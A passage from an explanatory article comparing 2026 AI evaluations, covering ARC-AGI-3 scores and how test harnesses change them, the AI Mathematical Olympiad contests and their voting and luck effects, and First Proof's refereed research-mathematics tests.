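According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs came first with "The Duck", which ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck turned the game into Python variables, and the model played by writing and running short programs. When the conversation grew too long, The Duck deleted the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that giving the model hand-made tools lowered the score, and that using better base models and showing the model the game as an image raised it.

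The other two entries showed pictures of the grid to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and asked for its next action. Reki, in second place, had the model plan up to four moves and update its notes about every ten steps. Reki's entry also used fixed rules for clicking, such as preferring small shapes in rare colours because these might be buttons. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, in third place, wrote a system that generated several possible moves and chose between them, but his best run did not use it. He also said that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, as one would expect if the hidden games work differently.

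Tufa Labs went on to win the whole contest with 72.56% on the private games, ahead of Fields Model, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Faisal reports that nobody reached 100%, so the $700,000 remained unclaimed.

### Commercial models: below 1%, then 7.8%

At launch, the foundation tested four commercial models on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, still below Opus 4.6.

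The foundation then reviewed 160 recordings of those last two models to find out why they failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often identified what a key did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two and scored 0%.

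The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, but it kept clicking on the targets.

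In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This was a large improvement, but OpenAI thought the score was too low for a model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beaten Pokémon FireRed. After reviewing the recordings, OpenAI concluded that the foundation's harness had caused much of the low performance.

### What each harness keeps and discards

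A model served over the internet doesn't remember earlier requests unless something sends or stores the earlier material. In a game lasting hundreds of moves, the harness decides how much of the past the model can use. The foundation's standard harness, as OpenAI described it in July, works like this:

1. It sends the model the conversation so far, ending with the latest grid.
2. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply, which must name an action. The reply can also contain notes.
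3. The harness plays the action and adds the reply and the new grid to the conversation. It discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

Suppose a model playing ar25 works out that the pieces move as mirror images. If it replies only with the name of a key, it will have to work this out again on the next turn. If it also writes "the pieces mirror each other", it can read that note on later turns until the harness drops the message.

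That can happen soon. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 grids. The human baseline for the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games, is about 50 actions. A model that took as many actions would lose access to the start of the level before finishing it, unless it had copied what it learned into newer notes.

The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer built for long conversations. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form the foundation cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary (compaction). The model in the example would still have its idea about the mirror on the next turn, even if it had written only the name of a key.

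When OpenAI tried both features with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The company argued that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both keep that reasoning available. On this view, the standard harness tested the model under conditions in which few people would use it.

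OpenAI ran this test itself, on games that anyone could study in advance. But both runs used the same model and games, so familiarity with the games is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result was a good reason to test the two features on hidden games, and the foundation did so with OpenAI's next major model.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. (The foundation's policy limits a run to $10,000, so it seems to have made an exception.)

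Developers can set how long Astra reasons before it replies. With the standard harness, raising this setting from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also reduced the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, the score was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the score was still 96.7% with reasoning turned off. That is hard to explain if the adapter helps mainly by keeping private reasoning, since there should have been little or none to keep. Perhaps the summaries of earlier play matter more. OpenAI's July figures don't show which feature matters more, because they cover only the two together.

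Astra also learned the games faster than most people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation noticed that Astra wrote down a game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used this to plan. The spring models had failed at something close to this when they noticed the effect of a key but could not fit it into a theory of the game.

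People then spread two comparisons that the tests don't support. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score and doesn't mention the harness there. Many reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, which admits it did this too, says the proper comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

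OpenAI also chose the highest of several adapter scores. At maximum effort Astra scored 98.6%, the figure in the draft that journalists received before the launch. The foundation runs each setting only once, so the 1.3-point difference between the two scores may well be luck, while the choice of harness made a difference of 37 points.

The foundation has since reported results for newer models, which Faisal summarizes. The table puts them beside the earlier ones.

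| Model | Results published (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Which score answers which question

The foundation wanted a common harness so that every model would face the same conditions, and it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who prepare it for the test. Its technical paper says that the official leaderboard uses no harness. But a model can't play a long game without software that determines what it will remember, and the standard harness does this too. Both of Astra's scores therefore depend on a harness as well as on the model.

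The paper's main evidence against special harnesses is an experiment in which researchers built them around three public games. The foundation then tested these harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a version of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones.

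TR87 is not one of the three games that the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the Duke harness seems to have worked very well on at least one new game, which weakens the example. The harness lets the model write code to search a record of everything it has seen and done. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who developed it, later won first place in the contest's paper track with this approach.

The experiment has little bearing on the adapter, because nobody built the adapter for ARC-AGI-3. According to the technology blog Noqta, François Chollet said in July that he would not allow harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but would allow general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. OpenAI's two features meet that condition. The foundation now also treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, and labels each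 score with the harness used.

The standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It is better for comparing companies, and it still separates their models, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. But equal conditions can favour some models over others. A model that usually writes its conclusions in its replies will lose less than one that has learned to leave them in its private reasoning, even if both understand the game equally well.

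The adapter score shows how well the model can perform with the features its developer provides. It is the more relevant score for judging whether current AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, and for these games it clearly can. But it is a poor way to rank the leading models, because they have almost no room left above 97.5%. Each developer also supplies its own method of storing and summarizing, so a difference between two companies' scores could come from the method rather than the model.

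The adapter also leaves the organizer with less control. The foundation still chooses the games, starts the run and counts the actions, but the developer's software determines what the model remembers, and the foundation can't inspect the reasoning it keeps. The standard harness only reduces this problem because, as the technical paper acknowledges, a company could be using its own tools behind its model's API.

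In the Kaggle competition, Tufa Labs could design its program specifically for these games but had to run it offline on limited hardware. The official leaderboard is meant to discount such game-specific design. Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but that doesn't make its small model better than Astra, because the harnesses differed and the Kaggle entries played a different set of hidden games.

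The scores do not establish whether a system has general intelligence. OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an era of generally intelligent systems, but the foundation declined to draw that conclusion, partly because the games are limited in scope and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike much of the world.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Because of Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, the leaderboard had no score for Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models available, for several months after its June 2026 release. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers could not opt out, although Anthropic said it would not train on the stored material and would normally delete it after 30 days.

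That was not enough for the ARC Prize Foundation. A record of an ARC-AGI-3 run shows how a hidden game responds to each action and, if the model wins, how to win. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the games. When Astra's scores came out in September, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no scores to compare them with.

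By then Anthropic had begun to change its terms. At the start of September, it announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes a description saying the system gives customers "complete privacy", equal to that of zero retention. CX Today reports that the system would provide this only "eventually", while still allowing Anthropic to guard against misuse.

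According to Anthropic's page on the subject, customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under the standard policies, and the new system is an option for organizations that have difficulty with Anthropic holding their data. Storage therefore seems to have remained the default, despite headlines about a dropped requirement.

The foundation's testing policy still requires zero-retention agreements with all providers, and the foundation has since published a score for Fable 5.2. It probably tested the model under the new safeguards or a separate agreement with Anthropic. Neither organization is known to have said which, so the public can't check what happened to the semi-private games after that test.

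## The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes: fifty new problems per contest

Only open models can win the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, and Kaggle runs them on its own machines, so data storage is not an issue. The trading firm XTX Markets created the $10 million prize fund in 2023. The aim is a publicly shared model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The first model to reach that level in an approved contest earns $5 million. Smaller Progress Prizes reward teams along the way, in contests that ended in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

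Under the rules that the organizer, AIMO Prize, set for the 2024 contest, a team must publish its code, method, data and model parameters to receive a prize. Teams usually start from a model that a company has released for anyone to download.

Each contest has ten example problems and two hidden sets of 50, one for the public leaderboard and one for the private ranking. All 110 problems in the 2026 contest were original, according to *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026), a talk on the Japanese company Sakana AI's entry. In 2025 a program had five hours, or six minutes per problem, on four NVIDIA L4 processors. In 2026 it had the same time on a single H100, which is much more powerful.

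Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. The 2026 contest allowed answers from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess would almost always be wrong. If the natural answer is a fraction, the problem asks for a whole number made from it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a problem from the 2025 contest that expresses a length as m/n in lowest terms and asks for m + n. A length of 3/4 would give the answer 7.

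### Why 29 and 34 are not a trend

| Contest ended | Level of the problems | Teams | Highest private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Intermediate school competitions | 1,161 | 29/50 (Numina) |
| 2025 | National olympiads | over 2,200 | 34/50 (NemoSkills) |
| 2026 | National olympiads up to the IMO | over 4,000 | below 47/50 |

Numina won $131,072 in 2024, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Its program attempted each problem 48 times and gave the most common answer.

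NemoSkills, a team of seven NVIDIA employees, won in 2025. They started from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and trained it on millions of solutions, most of them written by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The model reasoned in words and wrote and ran Python code. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the team fitted this into five hours. They stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made it 1.5 times faster, and sped up its writing by a factor of 1.8 with a second technique. The program also stopped working on a problem once enough attempts gave the same answer. It scored higher on the private problems than on the public ones, so the team had probably not tuned it too closely to the public set.

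The 2026 contest offered a much larger prize, $1,589,248, for a score of 47 (*Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a 2025 post on a mathematicians' forum). Under the 2024 rules, a team had to reach 47 on both the public and the private problems to win the equivalent prize, so one lucky run was not enough. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), another talk from the Sakana AI team, reports that nobody reached 47 in 2026 but does not name the winner or give the winning score. The highest public score was 46 in April, and Sakana AI's entry scored 43 on the public problems and 41.5 on the private ones.

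*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) puts these results, 29, 34 and 46, on one chart, but they aren't directly comparable. The organizers made the problems harder each time, so a program that scored 34 in 2025 might have scored well above 34 on the 2024 problems. The hardware also changed, and the 46 is a public score while the other two are private. Open models almost certainly improved, since scores rose while the problems got harder. To measure by how much, someone would have to run the old winning programs on the new problems, or the new programs on the old problems.

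The forum post also shows how much scores in a contest depend on the models available when it starts. By 1 December 2025, more than four months before the top public score reached 46, an entry had scored 38. Nitarach later averaged 39.3 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, without training it. Numina and NemoSkills had needed much more work to reach lower scores on easier problems.

A comparison on the same problems is more informative. With eight attempts per problem, Nitarach's program averaged 39.3 using gpt-oss-120b and 31.0 using the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The organizers also found that gpt-oss-120b did better than Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B on both hidden sets, however many attempts they allowed, although NVIDIA had claimed gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO for the Nemotron model. That claim was a poor predictor of these scores, but it may still be right, because the IMO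 requires proofs and AIMO requires only answers.

### OpenAI's o3-preview on the 2025 problems

In March 2025, AIMO Prize and OpenAI tested o3-preview, which had done very well on ARC-AGI-1, on the problems of the 2025 contest. Nitarach reports that it scored 50 out of 50 "with sufficient compute", compared with 34 for the best open entry on Kaggle.

A difference of 16 problems is too large to be luck, but o3-preview had two advantages. It was a stronger model than anything on Kaggle, and it didn't have to finish in five hours on four small processors. Running the NemoSkills program on better hardware, or giving o3-preview similar time and hardware limits, would help separate the effects of the two.

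A Kaggle program must also give a single answer per problem. Nitarach doesn't say whether o3-preview faced the same restriction. A perfect score would mean much less if the model could give several answers to a problem and needed only one to be right.

In the title of their September 2025 account of the test, the organizers argue that the gap between commercial and open models is shrinking. Their later results partly support this. They let gpt-oss-120b attempt each of the 50 private 2026 problems 100 times, and it found the right answer at least once for about 49 of them. Those problems were harder than the ones o3-preview had faced a year earlier. However, nobody could have submitted that result, because the program would have had no reliable way to pick the right answer from its 100 attempts. The gap also looks much wider in research mathematics, where First Proof (2026) found in October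 that the best system solved nine of ten problems and the one built on an open model solved none.

Giving the problems to OpenAI would count as a leak under the strict rule of Sculley and colleagues. Sharing them harms AIMO Prize less than it would harm the ARC Prize Foundation, because AIMO Prize writes new problems for every contest.

### How a program votes on its answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so several attempts at one problem can end in different answers. Most entries in 2026 made a number of attempts in parallel and took a vote. Nitarach's program worked like this:

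1. It divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems, starting with 342 seconds for each.
2. It began eight attempts at the problem, using the same instructions but different random choices. Each attempt could write and run Python code.
3. If four attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1, it stopped the others.
4. It took a vote, giving more weight to attempts in which the model had been more certain of its words.

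Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of finding the right answer and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A majority vote of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time. If each attempt has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. In practice, wrong answers usually vary more, which makes it easier for the right one to win.

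Sakana AI measured the effect on 285 problems it had collected from other sources. A single attempt by gpt-oss-120b was right 72.6% of the time, and a vote among eight attempts was right 77.9% of the time. In sixteen attempts, the model found the right answer at least once for 92.3% of the problems. So on roughly one problem in seven, the model could find the answer but voting would probably not select it.

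Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify". Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a program that has produced three different answers to an olympiad problem has no equally simple way to check which, if any, is correct. As a remedy, NemoSkills had proposed having the model compare its solutions and choose the best. Sakana AI thought this could add up to eight percentage points, but left it out because its effect varied too much.

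### One program, scores from 34 to 42

Nitarach submitted the same program 21 times, and it scored from 34 to 42 on the same 50 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A program's score would vary by about this much if it always solved 33 of the problems, never solved five, and had an even chance of solving each of the other twelve.

Some of the variation comes from the random choices in each attempt, and some from timing. Kaggle presented the problems one at a time in random order, and a program had to answer each before receiving the next, so it couldn't save its time for the problems on which extra attempts would help most. The processor may also have run faster on some days than others.

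Luck on this scale makes it hard to tell whether a change to the program helps. When Nitarach told the model to begin every problem by writing code, the first run scored 41, above the original program's average of 39.3. The next two runs scored 38 and 34, which lowered the new version's average to 37.7. A competitor who trusted the first run would have switched to a version that was probably worse.

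Nitarach also tried giving the eight attempts different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, and concluded that more variety makes the program worse. The evidence for this is weak, because each mixture was run only once and the scores of 40, 40 and 38 are all within one standard deviation of the original program's average. The evidence for the eight-point gap between the two gpt-oss models is much stronger.

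Real improvements could be smaller than the noise in the scores. Sakana AI trained gpt-oss-120b on 22,287 solutions by stronger models, which raised its voting score on the 285 problems from 77.9% to 78.6%. On a set of 50 problems, that gain is about 0.4 of a problem.

Training can also make a model's scores vary less. The model card for Onur Fidaner's 2026 entry, which FriendliAI hosts, gives standard deviations of 2.0 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 1.0 for Fidaner's trained version. Nakago argues that lower variation was not an advantage in this contest, though it would normally be expected to help.

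### Why gambling paid

Nitarach describes each submission as a lottery ticket and estimates that the original program had about a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more in any one run, which gives about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in 21 runs. Submitting repeatedly improves a team's place on the public leaderboard but doesn't help with the prizes, because a program that got 42 through luck will tend to fall back to its usual level in the private runs.

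The organizers tried to reduce the role of luck in the final ranking. According to Yoshihara, they ran each entry twice and averaged the scores, which is why Sakana AI's score includes a half point. Averaging two runs divides the standard deviation by √2, so a standard deviation of 2.0 points falls to about 1.4.

That isn't enough when many teams enter similar programs. Kaggle competitors often publish their code during a contest, and Nakago says that the best-scoring public program in 2026 had a high variance. Suppose 200 teams submit copies of a program that averages 39, with a standard deviation of 1.4 after averaging, and one careful team submits a program that averages 41, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The careful team's program would beat any particular copy about nine times in ten. But the highest of 200 scores is typically about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the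 top-scoring copy would typically reach almost 43 and probably beat the careful team's program.

Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit a high-variance program, about four will score 45, and a steadier program with a better average has almost no chance of matching them. Only the top few places win money, so a team loses no prize money by finishing 900th instead of 90th and has good reason to submit the high-variance program.

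Teams could use the time limit to do this. A cautious program reserves enough time for every problem. A more aggressive one might spend a long time on problems of medium difficulty, then make only a few attempts at the hardest ones, which works only if an early answer is right. Nakago thinks aggressive timing lowers the average score but raises the best possible one.

Nakago's team had put stability first, so Nakago is partly explaining why the team's own approach didn't win. The figure of four teams in 200 is an illustration, not a count of actual results. But the reasoning holds whenever many teams with programs of similar quality compete for a few prizes, and the large changes between the public and final rankings are consistent with it. Nakago compares the contest to a Kaggle competition on predicting college basketball results, in which winning entries usually include a deliberate bet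 on some team.

Nakago suggests reducing the role of luck by showing a program all the problems at the start, so that it can decide how to divide its time. Another idea is to let it submit several answers with a confidence level for each. This would make the scores harder to understand, and teams might use the extra answers to extract information about the hidden problems.

### Right answers without proofs

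A whole-number answer doesn't show how a program reached it. *02 Data Understanding*, by ironbar, lists an example problem from 2024 about a function f on the natural numbers that satisfies f(f(f(n))) = 8n − 7 and f(2n) = 2f(n) + 1. The task is to find f(100).

A program could guess that f has a simple form and try f(n) = 2n − 1. Applying this three times gives 2n − 1, then 4n − 3, then 8n − 7, as required. The second condition also holds, since both sides equal 4n − 1. The program can therefore answer 199 and get full credit without showing that every other function satisfying the conditions has the same value at 100. A proof would have to show this, and it is the harder part.

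Kevin Buzzard (2024), a mathematician who advises the prize, says he would happily give no points to someone who states the answer to a proof question without proving it. He accepts marking by answer alone for AIMO because its problems are supposed to have answers that are hard to find. This is a reasonable defence for a contest that must mark thousands of entries automatically, but it depends on the problem writers anticipating the shortcuts available to a program that can run Python.

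Štefánik and colleagues, whose advisers include one of the AIMO organizers, look for another kind of shortcut. They turn a problem into a template with adjustable numbers, write a short program to calculate each new answer, and test whether a model that solved the original can also solve the new versions. They report that changing the numbers can systematically mislead models including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro, which suggests that some of the original answers came from unreliable reasoning.

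However, a model's correct answer to an altered problem can be marked wrong if the program calculates the expected answer incorrectly. The program Štefánik and colleagues print for the m + n problem above considers only fractions with denominators below 1,000. If the triangle has BC = 100, CA = 120 and AB = 39, which their stated conditions allow, the exact denominator is 39,337, so the program would calculate the wrong answer. They may screen out such cases in practice, but the example shows that automatic variations need careful checking.

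Marking the proofs avoids relying on the final number. IMO judges give each solution up to 7 points, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes instructions for marking on the same scale. A complete proof gets 7, a proof with one small gap gets 6, and a solution that has the right central idea but lacks an essential part gets 4. An incomplete solution earns points for what it proves, not for correct claims it only asserts. The guess that f(n) = 2n − 1 would probably earn 2 points at most.

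In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest of this kind, with six IMO-style problems and experts to mark the proofs. Teams had to build on models from the OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus families, whose developers publish the training data as well as the parameters. Anyone can therefore search the data for problems that resemble the ones in the contest. The training data of gpt-oss-120b is not public, so outsiders have to trust that a new problem was new to the model. No result of the contest seems to have been widely reported.

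These fully open models are well behind the leading ones. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks on that year's IMO problems. NVIDIA has since published the recipe for a Nemotron system that scored 30 out of 42 on the same problems, one point above the threshold for a gold medal.

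## First Proof and the International Mathematical Olympiad: who runs the test

Even when a problem is new to every model, the developer can still run the test and decide what to report. In February 2026, First Proof, a project led by research mathematicians, released ten new research problems for anyone to attempt. In June and October, it instead published results from tests it had run itself.

### Problems from unfinished papers

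The eleven mathematicians who started the project took the problems from their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they had solved each problem but had not yet put the solution online or presented it in a talk. Most are lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The answers are proofs rather than numbers. A typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable problems a year, and each batch has ten.

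One problem from the second batch, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, can be explained with biased coins. Each coin lands heads with probability p and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is p on average. For which values of p is this total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

It fails for p = 0.4. With three coins of equal weight, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two land heads, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. One example can rule out a value of p, but proving that a value works requires an argument that covers every possible set of weights. Milojević and Sudakov did this for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the question to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be as hard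 as proving the conjecture.

For the first batch, the organizers posted encrypted solutions on their website and revealed them on 13 February, about a week after releasing the problems. Before the release, they had tried the problems on commercial models with data sharing for training turned off. Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30, so both companies had the problems before the public did, though not the solutions. For the second batch, contributors agreed to discuss their problems with an AI system only through a connection that stored no data.

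### February: anyone could enter and report

The first batch had no entry list, no official marking and no enforced rules. The organizers asked people to share complete transcripts of their work with AI systems, but did not require them to. They said the ten problems were not yet a benchmark. The best public models struggled with many of the problems in the organizers' preliminary tests, which allowed one attempt per problem.

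OpenAI had more success with an internal model, which it ran on all ten problems, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company considered at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. It had also been confident in another proof, which experts then found to be wrong.

OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems, including the ones its model had failed, and this allowed outsiders to find the mistake. But readers could not tell how many attempts each proof had taken or how much people had contributed. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". People who make such suggestions may be doing part of the mathematics, since choosing which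 failed idea to retry is often a large part of solving a problem.

The same article says that this help was strictly against the project's rules. The organizers later said they enforced no rules in the first batch, so the help breached at most the spirit of the exercise. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called the attempt a one-week "side-sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

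The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* describes some solutions as nearly impossible to check and says the AI's work could be hard to separate from that of the mathematicians guiding it. Scientific American's *AI gets a C on its hardest math test yet* reports that companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. Better models probably explain some of that difference, but human help and repeated attempts could also contribute.

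### June: one run, with expert referees

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Each team handed over a program that used only publicly available models.
2. First Proof started a fresh rented computer for each program and gave it a file containing the ten problems.
3. The program had 24 hours to write ten proofs, with no further input from anyone. It could use the internet.
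4. First Proof gave the proofs animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees would not know which system had written them.
5. Two or three specialists reviewed each proof, and the editors used their reports to reach a verdict.

The models still ran on their developers' servers, unlike those in a Kaggle contest. The organizers call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems right. A company could in theory interfere with requests to its own model, but the test used the same service that any customer could buy.

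A proof passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and failed if they required major revisions or rejected it. Referees were to count an error or gap as minor if a competent specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
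|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The four systems solved seven problems between them. The three academic teams each built a harness that called a model many times and checked its work, while OpenAI supplied a single prompt. ProofCouncil solved one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at 27 times the cost.

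The referees caught errors that a developer could easily have missed. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quickly derived the result from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's own papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, the same model's supposedly complete proof cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as though it held everywhere. The organizers say a non-specialist would have had trouble finding this error.

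### Why the best score could be five, six or seven

ProofCouncil's six passes include the coin problem, although it did not find every value of p that works. It ruled out all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the inequality holds when p is 1/n for any whole number n, or 2/n for any whole number n of at least 6. It missed the connection to the old conjecture, and so missed the result for all very small p. All three referees still recommended minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and partly new. This was reasonable, since the human solution was also incomplete, but a stricter reading of the question would have reduced ProofCouncil's passes to five.

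On another problem, errors from OpenAI's servers lasted so long that ProofCouncil produced nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution, which came from a separate retry, passed. The organizers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too, since it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems to reach nine, which implies a score of seven in June, but the verdicts published in June add up to six.

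Timeouts or a similar fault also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, according to its developers, so its single pass is weak evidence of what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do. Organizers have to decide how to handle such faults even when every team has the same computer and deadline. Here they published the programs, logs and referee reports, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can recalculate the scores.

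### What else changed after February

OpenAI's internal model apparently solved at least five problems in February, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five in June without human help. These results do not show that the human help in February made no difference. The table includes the third batch, which First Proof ran in October.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
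| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Entrants | Anyone | 4 systems | 5 systems |
| Models allowed | Any | Public only | Public only |
| Who ran the test | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Not checked | None | None |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees |
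| Best score | No official score | 6 | 9 |

The June problems were different, and their human proofs could be longer. The models were newer, which should have raised the scores, but companies could no longer enter unreleased models. To isolate the effect of the organizers' control, a developer would have to run a model on a new batch of problems in its own way, and the organizers would then have to run the same model on the same problems under their rules.

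*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The June results were therefore a good guide to how well the AI that a mathematician could buy performed, but they didn't reliably show what the best AI in existence could do. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the companies' internal models to be included.

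The selection of problems may also have affected the scores. Before the second batch, contributors tried their problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and versions of GPT-5.5, none of which solved any of the final ten. They could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it without data storage. Momus was therefore tested only on problems that its main model had already failed, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not. The effect was probably small, because the organizers dropped only two problems at this stage.

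### New problems with old relatives

Richard Schwartz contributed a problem closely related to his published theorem on how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He had changed the setting so that a model could not just quote the theorem. It would have to find its own proof or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate the argument into the new setting. Three of the four systems translated the argument. Some of the proofs followed his paper line by line and reused the labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it as the source of the argument.

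Knowing the paper made Schwartz's new problem much easier to solve. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew it to solve the problem fairly quickly, whereas the original question had been open for almost 50 years. The new problem had never been online, so this was not contamination in the usual sense, and translating a proof is real mathematical work. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the problems no system solved tended to be further from anything in the literature.

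The time people needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how hard it would be for the systems. Two mathematicians spent four or five months on the problem that ProofCouncil missed because of the server errors, but the two systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro that produced a proof both solved it. Guth spent a third of his time for about two weeks on his problem, and no system made substantial progress on the whole problem.

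### October: nine out of ten

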